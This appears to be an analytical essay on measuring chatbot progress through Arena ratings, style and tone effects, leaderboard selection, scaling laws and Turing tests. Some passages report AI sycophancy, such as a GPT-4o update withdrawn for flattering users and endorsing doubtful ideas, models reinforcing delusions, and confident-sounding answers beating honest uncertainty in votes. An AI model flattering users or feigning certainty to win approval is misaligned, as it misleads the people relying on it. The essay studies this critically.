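rating = 159.42 · year − 321,515

On a chart of ratings this is plain linear growth. But 159 points correspond to odds of 2.5, so each year's frontier model would beat the previous year's in 71% of votes. If the new model of each year keeps facing the same old opponent, its odds multiply by 2.5 every year and double about every nine months:

| Years since the old model | Lead in points | Odds against the old model | Win rate against the old model | Win rate against last year's model |
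|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 2.5 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 319 | 6.3 | 86% | 71% |
| 3 | 478 | 16 | 94% | 71% |
| 4 | 638 | 39 | 98% | 71% |

The points rise linearly, so the odds that the newest model beats the old model grow exponentially. Its win rate against the old model follows the upper half of an S-curve, rising more slowly as it approaches 100%, and its win rate against the previous year's model stays the same each year.

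But the odds measure only how consistently people prefer one model, not how strongly. If a new chatbot's answers were always slightly clearer than the old one's, and voters always noticed, it would win every vote and its lead in points would have no upper limit, even though the improvement was tiny. A chatbot that was far better on one prompt in ten and no different on the rest would win all of the first group and half of the others, or 55% of the votes, and gain just 35 points. Odds that double every nine months are therefore not evidence that the quality of conversation doubles every nine months.

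### Ratings from different years

Arena has published its complete leaderboard history as a dataset. In the announcement, it says that the average rating of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later. That is roughly 170 points a year, close to the slope of the forecasters' line.

But this comparison takes each rating from the leaderboard of its own day, and the scale shifted between those dates. When LMSYS launched the site, in a post also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the small open model Vicuna-13B led with 1,169 points. The larger Vicuna-33B had 1,093 in December 2023, yet it ranks higher in the November 2026 edition, which rates both models on the same scale (375th, against 393rd for Vicuna-13B).

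The scale has shifted upward, raising the scores of two models that OpenAI had not improved. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 rose from 1,201 points in December 2023 to about 1,290 today. GPT-4.5 rose from 1,398 shortly after its release in February 2025 to 1,441 in the October 2025 ranking shown in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*.

This is partly because a Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between ratings, so whoever runs the fit has to choose the zero point. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124 in LMArena's example of how to use its code, but it scored 1,451 on the website in October 2025.

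If every rating shifted by the same amount, growth rates would not change. But the ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 shifted by different amounts over different periods, and changes such as style control, new filters and new opponents can also widen or narrow the gaps between models. The safest way to measure progress is to take all the ratings from one edition.

### The rise on a single scale

The November edition gives exact ratings for the leaders but only ranks for most older models. Their ratings still have to lie between those of the models above and below them. The original GPT-4, for example, ranks 307th. The closest models with known ratings are Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model in 294th place with 1,305 points, and a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B in 314th place, which had 1,280 in another recent edition from Arena. The other ranges in this table come from nearby models in the same way:

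| Model | Release | Rank in November 2026 | Rating on the current scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 307 | 1,280–1,305 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 236 | 1,342–1,382 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 168 | 1,382 to about 1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 95 | about 1,450 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 24 | 1,480–1,493 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 7 | 1,503 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1 | 1,527 |

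The value for Gemini 2.5 Pro is its October 2025 rating, and the scale has been fairly stable since then. The lower limit for Gemini 3 Pro comes from the edition of 22 October 2026, as reproduced in *Chatbot Arena*, a page on LLM Reference, a site that collects test results for AI models.

The table omits GPT-5 because it is not at the frontier on this scale. In its high-effort setting, it ranks 113th, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models OpenAI had released months earlier, GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. GPT-5 did set a record on METR's software tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which Arena added in September 2026, is also outside the top 15.

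Over the longest period, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the frontier rose by 198 to 223 points in just under three years. That is about 70 to 75 points a year, less than half the slope of the 2025 line:

| Period | Points a year | Odds multiply each year by | Win rate against a model one year older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' line of February 2025 | 159 | 2.5 | 71% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (14 months) | 32–87 | 1.2–1.7 | 55–62% |
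| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 (21 months) | 70–93 | 1.5–1.7 | 60–63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Gemini 4 Carbon (under 9 months) | 33 | 1.2 | 55% |

Gemini 4 Carbon, the leading chatbot of late 2026, came out a little over three and a half years after the original GPT-4. If scores had followed the line, rising 159 points a year, it would win 97% of votes against GPT-4. Its actual lead on the November scale is between 222 and 247 points, which implies that it would win about 80%, counting each tie as half a win.

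It is unclear exactly why the older line was so steep. The forecasters used an earlier version of the scale, and the usual leaderboard did not yet adjust for length and formatting. If newer models write longer and better-formatted answers, that adjustment reduces their lead. The slope also depends on which models are included in the fit.

Using a single edition does not remove every difference between periods, however. Many of the votes on GPT-4 date from 2023 and reflect the prompts and expectations of that time, but the fit treats them as if they were new. LMSYS ran into this problem in December 2023, when the March version of GPT-4 was 49 points ahead of the June version. The group suggested that a change in who was voting, or in which opponents the older version had faced, might explain the gap. In November 2026 the gap is 31 points at most. An uncertainty of a few dozen points is small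 next to a 200-point rise over three years, but it could easily distort the growth rate for a single year.

### How large is the slowdown of 2026?

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared on the leaderboard in early February 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon in late October. Carbon scored 24 points higher, which means it would win 53% of direct votes between the two. At the preceding period's rate of 70 to 93 points a year, the frontier would have gained 50 to 67 points in that time. On this measure, progress slowed by somewhat more than half.

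In the 28 October edition, LLM Reference gives Carbon 1,527.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1,518 to 1,537, based on 4,403 votes. Models with ten times as many votes have margins of about four points. The real gap between Carbon and Opus 4.6 is therefore probably between 14 and 34 points, or 19 to 47 points a year. Even 47 points a year is well below the earlier pace. The comparison is also slightly biased in Carbon's favour, because when several models are similar, the one that tops the leaderboard is likely to have had some luck with its votes.

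An average of 33 points a year hides how unevenly those points arrived:

| Model | Added to the text leaderboard | Rating in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 1,503 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 1,504 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | early September | 1,502 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | late September | 1,507 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 1,520 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | late October | 1,527 |

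For more than seven months the frontier hardly moved, and the few points it gained are within the margin of error. It then rose by 20 points in about five weeks, all of it from Google's Gemini 4 models. Growth therefore seemed to have stopped by mid-September but looked faster than ever in October alone. Nine months with one pause and one jump are too short to establish a new growth rate, but they do show that the frontier fell behind its earlier pace.

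The 2025 line gives a similar picture. Extended to late October 2026, it reaches about 1,600, and Carbon is more than 70 points below that. Arena's scale moved up during 2025, since GPT-4.5 gained 43 points between early 2025 and October of that year, so a lowering of the scale does not explain the shortfall. Adjusted for a shift of that size, the line would now stand near 1,645 and the shortfall would be almost 120 points.

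The same rise of about 40 points in the scale can also explain why progress seemed to accelerate in 2025. That autumn, GPT-5 had 1,442 points, 36 more than the line predicted for its release date. The rise doesn't explain GPT-4.5's score, which was already 62 points above the line on the scale of early 2025. So the best models were above the line from the start, and less than two years later the best models were far below it.

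Arena does not appear to have reset the scale since then. Its changelog from July 2025 to late October 2026 lists new filters, weights and kinds of votes, but no change to the zero point. When Arena overhauled its data processing in January 2026, it reported minimal changes to the rankings. Individual ratings have also stayed nearly constant. Granite 4.1 8B had 1,306 points in Arena's earlier edition and has 1,305 in November. Meta's Muse Spark had 1,491 in May and is slightly below 1,490 in November, judging by its rank of 20th. Even a reset would not affect the 24-point gap, because both ratings come from the same edition.

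The slowdown in the ratings is therefore real, but it shows only that voters prefer new models to old ones less reliably than before. Whether the conversations stopped improving for most of 2026 depends on what voters respond to when they choose.

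## Do the votes measure better conversation, or style, flattery and selection?

Arena ratings measure which answers people prefer, and people may prefer an answer because it is longer and looks more thorough, or because it flatters them. Developers can also test many versions of a model in private and release the one that wins the most votes. Any of these could raise ratings without improving the conversation.

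### Length and formatting

In August 2024, the small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked level with far larger models on Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether the look of the answers was responsible. The method, "style control", adds style to the Bradley–Terry fit as if it were a competitor with a strength of its own. For a vote between models A and B, the formula becomes

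log-odds that A wins = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here a and b are the logarithms of the two models' strengths. The four z values are the differences between the answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight voters give to the corresponding difference. Fitting the equation to the recorded votes estimates the strengths and weights together.

Each difference is the gap between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. LMSYS then put all four differences on a common scale to make their weights comparable.

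Length had a weight of 0.249, and lists, headings and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 1.28 times the odds of winning, equal to a lead of 43 rating points. Suppose a model always writes answers that much longer and wins 60% of its votes, which is a lead of 70 points. Style control attributes 43 points to length and reduces the model's lead to 27.

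The adjustment changed many ranks, though not the first place:

| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and also more likely to be correct, so the fit may attribute some of the benefit of better reasoning to length. Style can also make an answer better. A list can make a recipe easier to follow, so removing the advantage of lists also removes a real improvement.

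Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and turned off its style adjustment by default for its search leaderboard. Scale AI's rival ranking, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, adjusts for loading time as well as style, because a slow answer can lose a vote whatever its content.

### Tone, flattery and persuasion

Tone is harder to measure than length and formatting, so in a later analysis Arena had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke.

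A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, but tone alone may not have caused it, since models that write cheerfully may also write better answers. Arena added tone and emojis to its statistical model to separate the effect of style from the quality of the answers, and a positive tone still helped. With this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

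Flattery, or sycophancy, means telling users what they want to hear even when that makes an answer less accurate or the advice worse, so it differs from a friendly tone. Voters would reward it if they liked agreement and did not notice the loss of quality. *Style Over Substance* (2025) provides some experimental support for the second condition. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges more reliable on facts, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments. The experiment did not test whether people prefer to be agreed with.

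In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become excessively flattering and endorsed users' doubtful ideas. OpenAI said it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that people who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Those ratings came from ChatGPT rather than Arena, but an Arena vote is also a quick judgement, usually made before the user has acted on the advice.

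The high Arena ratings of mid-2025 led to a stronger suspicion, that new models were gaining votes by becoming more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 71 points above the forecasters' line for its release date, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 was 43 points above the line for its own. Both models also did badly on Spiral-Bench, a test of whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions.

Two models are little evidence for a general pattern, and there are other explanations. The forecasters had data on few frontier models, so their trend line may have been wrong from the start. Reasoning models may have improved faster than their predecessors. Arena had also changed its method, and the upward shift of about 40 points in its scale could account for nearly all of R1's excess over the line and more than half of Gemini's. Models without a reputation for flattery were above the line too.

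*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) gives a better idea of how much each feature of an answer adds to its appeal. This preliminary economics paper bases its estimates on Arena votes and conversations from 2024 and 2025. Users favoured answers from models with high benchmark scores. They also preferred a positive tone to a neutral one and strongly disliked tentative answers, so a chatbot that admits uncertainty can lose votes to one that sounds sure of itself. Answers from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive over time.

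Caoui then estimates that the value users got from the available chatbots rose by 38 to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. For the average user, Caoui attributes 61% of this gain to "model intelligence", which covers benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can take in at once. The other 39% comes from qualities such as tone, readability and formatting. These qualities account for 29% of the gain in coding and 44 to 47% in practical guidance.

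These shares are of estimated value to users, not rating points, and benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of intelligence. But the shares make it unlikely that style or flattery produced most of the rise in votes. They also show that how an answer is written matters most for the kinds of prompt closest to everyday conversation. Some of that effect is better writing and some may be flattery, and votes can't distinguish the two.

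### Private testing and the choice of the best version

Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest example of a model tuned for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the public release. Arena responded that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model for human preference, and added the public version to the site. The programmer Simon Willison, in *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top". The released model did not have this tuning and ranked lower.

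Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's rules made this kind of selection systematic. They combined several datasets covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025, and identified 27 private versions from Meta, all tested in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

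Private testing inflates ratings because every rating contains some luck. If a developer tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average exceed the model's true level, and by more when more versions are tested. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the detailed account.

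Arena replied that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers let the versions vary, and that they had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It calculated that a developer who tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that new votes after release would shrink this gain to nothing. A rough check supports the 11-point figure. With 3,000 votes, chance shifts a rating by about 6 points either way, and the luckiest of 50 equally good versions will typically score a little over twice that far above its true level, or 14 points. Ties reduce the role of chance and bring the result close to Arena's. With only 1,000 votes each, the gain would be about 25 points.

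As a test, Singh and colleagues also entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, on the site twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the scores do not differ meaningfully. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who may keep the higher score benefits even when the difference is due to chance.

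Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that probably reflects more than luck. If so, a developer who picks the higher-scoring version gets a model that voters do prefer, and later votes will not remove that advantage. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Whether it is positive depends on why voters preferred the chosen version, since they may have liked its tone or flattery.

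The second criticism was that some developers receive much more data than others. Developers whose models appear more often see more of the visitors' prompts, and the researchers estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. On its busiest day, a single model from either company took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often for the sake of its visitors, and that open models had accounted for 40.9% of the comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. These figures differ mostly because of definitions. The researchers counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models whose developers publish only the weights (29.7%), and together the two groups come close to Arena's figure.

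To find out whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a small language model three times with different shares of Arena data and tested it against Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and MMLU is a general knowledge test. The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score did not improve. Arena notes that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not measure the effect on human votes. It does show how a model can become much better at what Arena's visitors ask without becoming more capable in general. Old prompts are also useful for preparing a model because some recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January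 2025.

Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena also promises a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had all but disappeared from the site, but only 47 that Arena had officially listed as retired. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the public will get the same one. But companies may still test several versions in private, and Arena still does not publish the results of those they withdraw. The researchers had asked Arena to end withdrawals and limit companies to, for example, three versions at a time.

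Luck matters little to the long-term trend, because an excess of 10 or even 25 points is small beside the rise of about 200 points between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It matters more in 2026, when the frontier gained only 24 points in nearly nine months. But private testing inflates new models' scores, so it would have made that gain look too large. It could contribute to a slowdown only if the lucky excess had been larger before. The preliminary marking may have had that effect, but only once and by a few points.

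### Did changes in Arena's method slow the growth?

Arena kept changing its method during the same period, which could have produced the slowdown. The September 2025 filter removes visitors whose votes look arbitrary. Arbitrary votes pull every result toward 50%. If one vote in ten is random, a model that would otherwise win 76% of its votes wins only 73%, and its lead shrinks from 200 points to 176. Removing such votes should therefore widen the gaps between models and make progress look faster.

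In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ongoing chats. These votes should have a similar effect, because they include no ties and involve more coding and harder prompts, where the newest models have the best chance to stand out. The accompanying corrections for position and company don't obviously lower the ratings of new models relative to older ones. The company correction could lower the ratings of models from companies with popular chatbots, but it would affect both their old and new models.

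Retired models are a more serious problem for comparisons across years. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, gradually shifting from the first kind to the second. When one model was removed halfway through, the ranking of all four changed, because the removed model's results reflected only the earlier tasks. Arena's prompts have also shifted, with the share in languages other than English rising from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. An old model that was weak in Russian or Korean may therefore be rated too high today, which would make progress since then look too small. This could distort the measured gap between GPT-4 and current models, but would hardly affect the gap between two models released in 2026.

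### Why did ratings rise so little in 2026?

METR's measured time horizons kept growing after Claude Opus 4.6, and so did some of the abilities it tested in November, which contradicts the idea that AI models stopped improving for much of the year. If there was a slowdown that the method doesn't explain, it affected what voters notice and not AI in general.

Voters may no longer be able to tell good answers apart on easy prompts. When two models both explain correctly and readably why the sky is blue, the vote between them is close to random, even if one model is much better on harder questions. In November 2025, Arena created a leaderboard for "Expert" prompts, which are selected for being specific and requiring deep reasoning. They make up 5.5% of all prompts, compared with about a third for the older "Hard" category. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models on general and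 Expert prompts, using data from December 2025, and concludes that Expert prompts help to identify the best model.

Because these shares are so small, a model can improve a lot on such prompts while its overall rating barely changes. Suppose a new model leads its predecessor by 100 points on Expert prompts, winning 64% of those votes, and is no better on anything else. It would win 50.8% of all votes and gain only 5 points overall. Gemini 4 Carbon's 24-point overall lead over Opus 4.6 could reflect a lead of about 73 points on Hard prompts if voters saw no difference on the other two-thirds of prompts.

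Comparing these two models on Hard and Expert prompts would therefore test this explanation directly. If Carbon leads by 70 points or more on Hard prompts, easy questions are hiding most of the progress, but not if it leads by about 24 points, as it does overall. The test also needs an earlier pair, such as GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, because hard prompts may always have produced wider gaps. Without these comparisons, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

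There is already some evidence against it. The harder, decisive votes that Arena added in May did not lift new models above Opus 4.6 during the summer. Ratings jumped with the Gemini 4 models in the autumn, which suggests that voters could still recognise an answer they liked better. Easy prompts may reduce the growth in ratings, but the ratings had not reached a ceiling.

Another possibility is that developers have focused on coding and agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and that improvements there barely affect ordinary chat. Caoui's estimates make this plausible, because users preferred models with high coding scores when they asked about code or mathematics but liked them less for writing, casual conversation and looking up information. Training for code may have reduced fluency, although the estimates cannot prove it.

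Individual models' results also fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is outside the top 15 on text. In a recent price comparison, Arena lists Claude Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.6 per million tokens, with a text rating one point higher, so customers who choose Fable 5 are presumably paying for something other than more agreeable chat.

Developers may also care less about the votes. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Arena's prompts were often unlike what people do in Meta's products, and that Meta would judge its models mainly by how people used and valued those products. If other companies did the same, ratings would rise more slowly even if conversations kept improving as fast as before.

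The shift toward coding and agents seems to be the best of the three explanations, and easy prompts probably contributed. The evidence is circumstantial because companies do not publish how they divide their training effort. Some conversational skills may still have improved. In September 2026, Arena reported that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections from users than other models did in its agent sessions. Votes on single answers largely miss this kind of progress because the voter has not yet had to correct anything.

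## How is fluency measured, and is there room left to improve?

Ordinary chat may have gained little in 2026 because chatbots already wrote about as well as people do. Researchers can check this by using software to score how well a language model predicts text that people wrote, or by asking people to tell a model's writing from a human's.

### Prediction error and perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually follows had a probability of p, the model's error on it is −ln p. This is 0 when the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. The average error over n tokens is called the loss:

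loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity expresses the same result in a more readable form:

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model reads "Please pass the salt" as four tokens:

| Token | Please | pass | the | salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave it | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Error | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The average error is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equaled that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

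Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and this alone changes the perplexity. The four probabilities multiply to 1/256, the probability of the whole sentence. Another model might give the sentence the same probability but split it into eight tokens. Its perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, which is 2, although it predicts the sentence no better. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the total error by the text's length in bytes. Both models have a total error of 8 bits, because 256 is 2⁸. The sentence is 20 bytes long, so both score 0.4 bits per byte.

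Even then, scores depend on the text, and which model predicts dialogue better can depend on the kind of dialogue. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared their model Chinchilla with two larger ones on a big mixed collection of texts. Chinchilla scored 0.34 bits per byte (lower is better) on program code, 0.87 on film subtitles and 1.03 on chat logs from Ubuntu operating system users. Jurassic-1, one of the larger models, was slightly worse on the subtitles, at 0.88, but much better on the chat logs, at 0.86.

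Training data can distort the comparison further, because a model may partly memorize text it was trained on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, omits results for four Wikipedia-based perplexity tests because the training data contained almost all of their text.

Even a fair comparison of perplexities would not measure how well models converse. A model gets a better perplexity score by assigning higher probability to what people wrote, and the most likely reply to a question on an internet forum may be a joke or a second person with the same problem. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so a wrong digit in the dose of a medicine counts no more than an unusual adjective. And because the test text is already written, the test doesn't show how a model's earlier replies affect the rest of a conversation.

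*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this gap. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models that developers had trained further. On questions that mainly require knowledge, base models scored close to the best further-trained models that used the same computing power, but they fell well short on following instructions.

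### A floor and diminishing returns

Hoffmann and colleagues are also the source of the best-known formula for how loss falls as models grow. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this equation to the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as models get larger, and the third shrinks as they train on more data. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training reveals which name a stranger will write after "My sister is called".

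The paper put the floor at 1.69, with exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the errors worse. Their corrected version is

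loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.974, which is 0.157 above the floor. About half of that gap is due to the model's limited size and half to its limited data.

To see what further progress costs, suppose that developers always divide additional computing power between size and data in the most effective way. According to the formula, equal reductions in loss then require the following amounts of computing power:

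| Loss | Perplexity | Computing power (Chinchilla = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.974 | 7.20 | 1 | |
| 1.934 | 6.92 | 5 | 5 times |
| 1.894 | 6.65 | 55 | 11 times |
| 1.854 | 6.38 | 3,400 | 63 times |
| 1.817 (floor) | 6.15 | unlimited | |

The loss falls by 0.04 with each row until it reaches the floor. Each step multiplies the computing power needed by a larger factor than the step before. The lower rows go far beyond the models used for the fit, so they illustrate the formula and are not a forecast.

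Halving the gap between a model's loss and the floor takes about 49 times as much computing power, whatever the size of the gap. If computing power doubles every five to six months, as it did for leading models between 2010 and 2024, the gap halves every 28 to 34 months. Exponential growth in computing power therefore shrinks the gap exponentially, while the loss levels off toward the floor.

How much room remains depends on where the floor is, and no one can measure that directly. Chinchilla is 0.157 above the floor estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues, but 0.23 above it using the coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor also has a standard error of 0.03, which is large compared with a gap of 0.157.

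A small reduction in loss can also come with a large improvement in other abilities. DeepMind's older model Gopher used the same computing budget as Chinchilla but had four times the parameters and was trained on less than a quarter of the data. The corrected formula puts their losses less than 0.03 apart, yet Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, the general knowledge test. So a flattening loss curve does not mean that a model's other abilities are flattening.

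### Do the scaling laws still describe current models?

Researchers still use the 2022 formula widely, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes, but it has proved less reliable for prediction. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula, when fitted to small training runs, predicted the loss of larger ones poorly, and that the errors grew as the gap in computing power increased. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that when models were trained for much longer than usual for their size, the formula was "not flexible enough" to fit small and large models together.

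Such long training has become common. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers now far exceed this ratio because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The older formula also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) criticises earlier scaling laws for assuming that developers train a model once and query it once, whereas many systems now make several attempts at a problem.

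Zhang and colleagues used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best test scores developers had achieved at each level of training computation. On each of six tests, an S-curve in the logarithm of training computation described these scores well. On four tests, the curve hardly moved from one generation of models to the next, while in mathematics later models kept beating the earlier curve. For following instructions, the estimated best score was 83% at 10²⁴ operations, less than twice the computation used to train Chinchilla, so models could gain at most 17 more points.

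The broad pattern of diminishing returns has held up better than the formula's exact numbers. But the pattern describes the first stage of training, and much of the recent progress in AI has come from later training and from giving models longer to work. We also can't track perplexity year by year for the leading chatbots, because their developers rarely publish comparable figures.

### Can readers recognise machine-written text?

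Human judgements of fluency reached a limit much earlier. In 2020, OpenAI asked people in the United States whether a human or a machine had written short news articles. GPT-3 wrote its articles from the headlines and subtitles of real ones. Readers correctly identified GPT-3's articles about 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised about 86% of the articles from a deliberately bad control model, a small version of GPT-3 with extra randomness.

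OpenAI then repeated the test with articles of about 500 words, using roughly 80 participants for each model. Accuracy was again 52% for GPT-3, with a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 57%, and 88% for the control. These percentages exclude "I don't know" answers, which made up about 11% of the answers for GPT-3.

Individual articles varied widely around this average. Only 12% of readers recognised GPT-3's article about a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written. The easiest article to recognise, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, repeated one sentence several times, and 61% of readers identified it.

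Readers' accuracy fell toward 50% as the models grew. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that people reached only about 55% even with special instructions and examples.

On this test, written fluency was therefore close to saturation more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. But the test used news articles, so readers could not ask GPT-3 a question, point out a contradiction or change the subject.

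### The three-party Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that does allow questions. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the test's pass mark.

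In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported a test closer to Turing's design than most earlier ones. A judge chats with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes decides which one is human. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a later replication.

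*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a first experiment with 126 university students and a second with 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be either judges or the humans being judged.

Some systems received only a short instruction that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For the replication, the researchers recruited another 205 people on Prolific and extended the chats to 15 minutes. The table shows how often judges chose each system over the real person:

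| System | Prompt | After 5 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 | persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 | no persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no persona | 21% | |

ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check on whether the judges were paying attention. If they had been guessing, ELIZA would also have won about half the time. They chose it over a person less often, in almost one game in four, so even a very weak system does not score near zero.

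### Why 50% is the reference point

In a three-party test, a judge who can't tell the two partners apart has to guess, so a system indistinguishable from people would win 50% of the time.

GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that judges usually mistook it for the human, not that it was more human than people. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of the test, a machine's best possible score is 50%. A much higher score shows that judges noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine in 73% of games, but Llama in only 56%, so Llama was harder to tell from a person despite its lower score.

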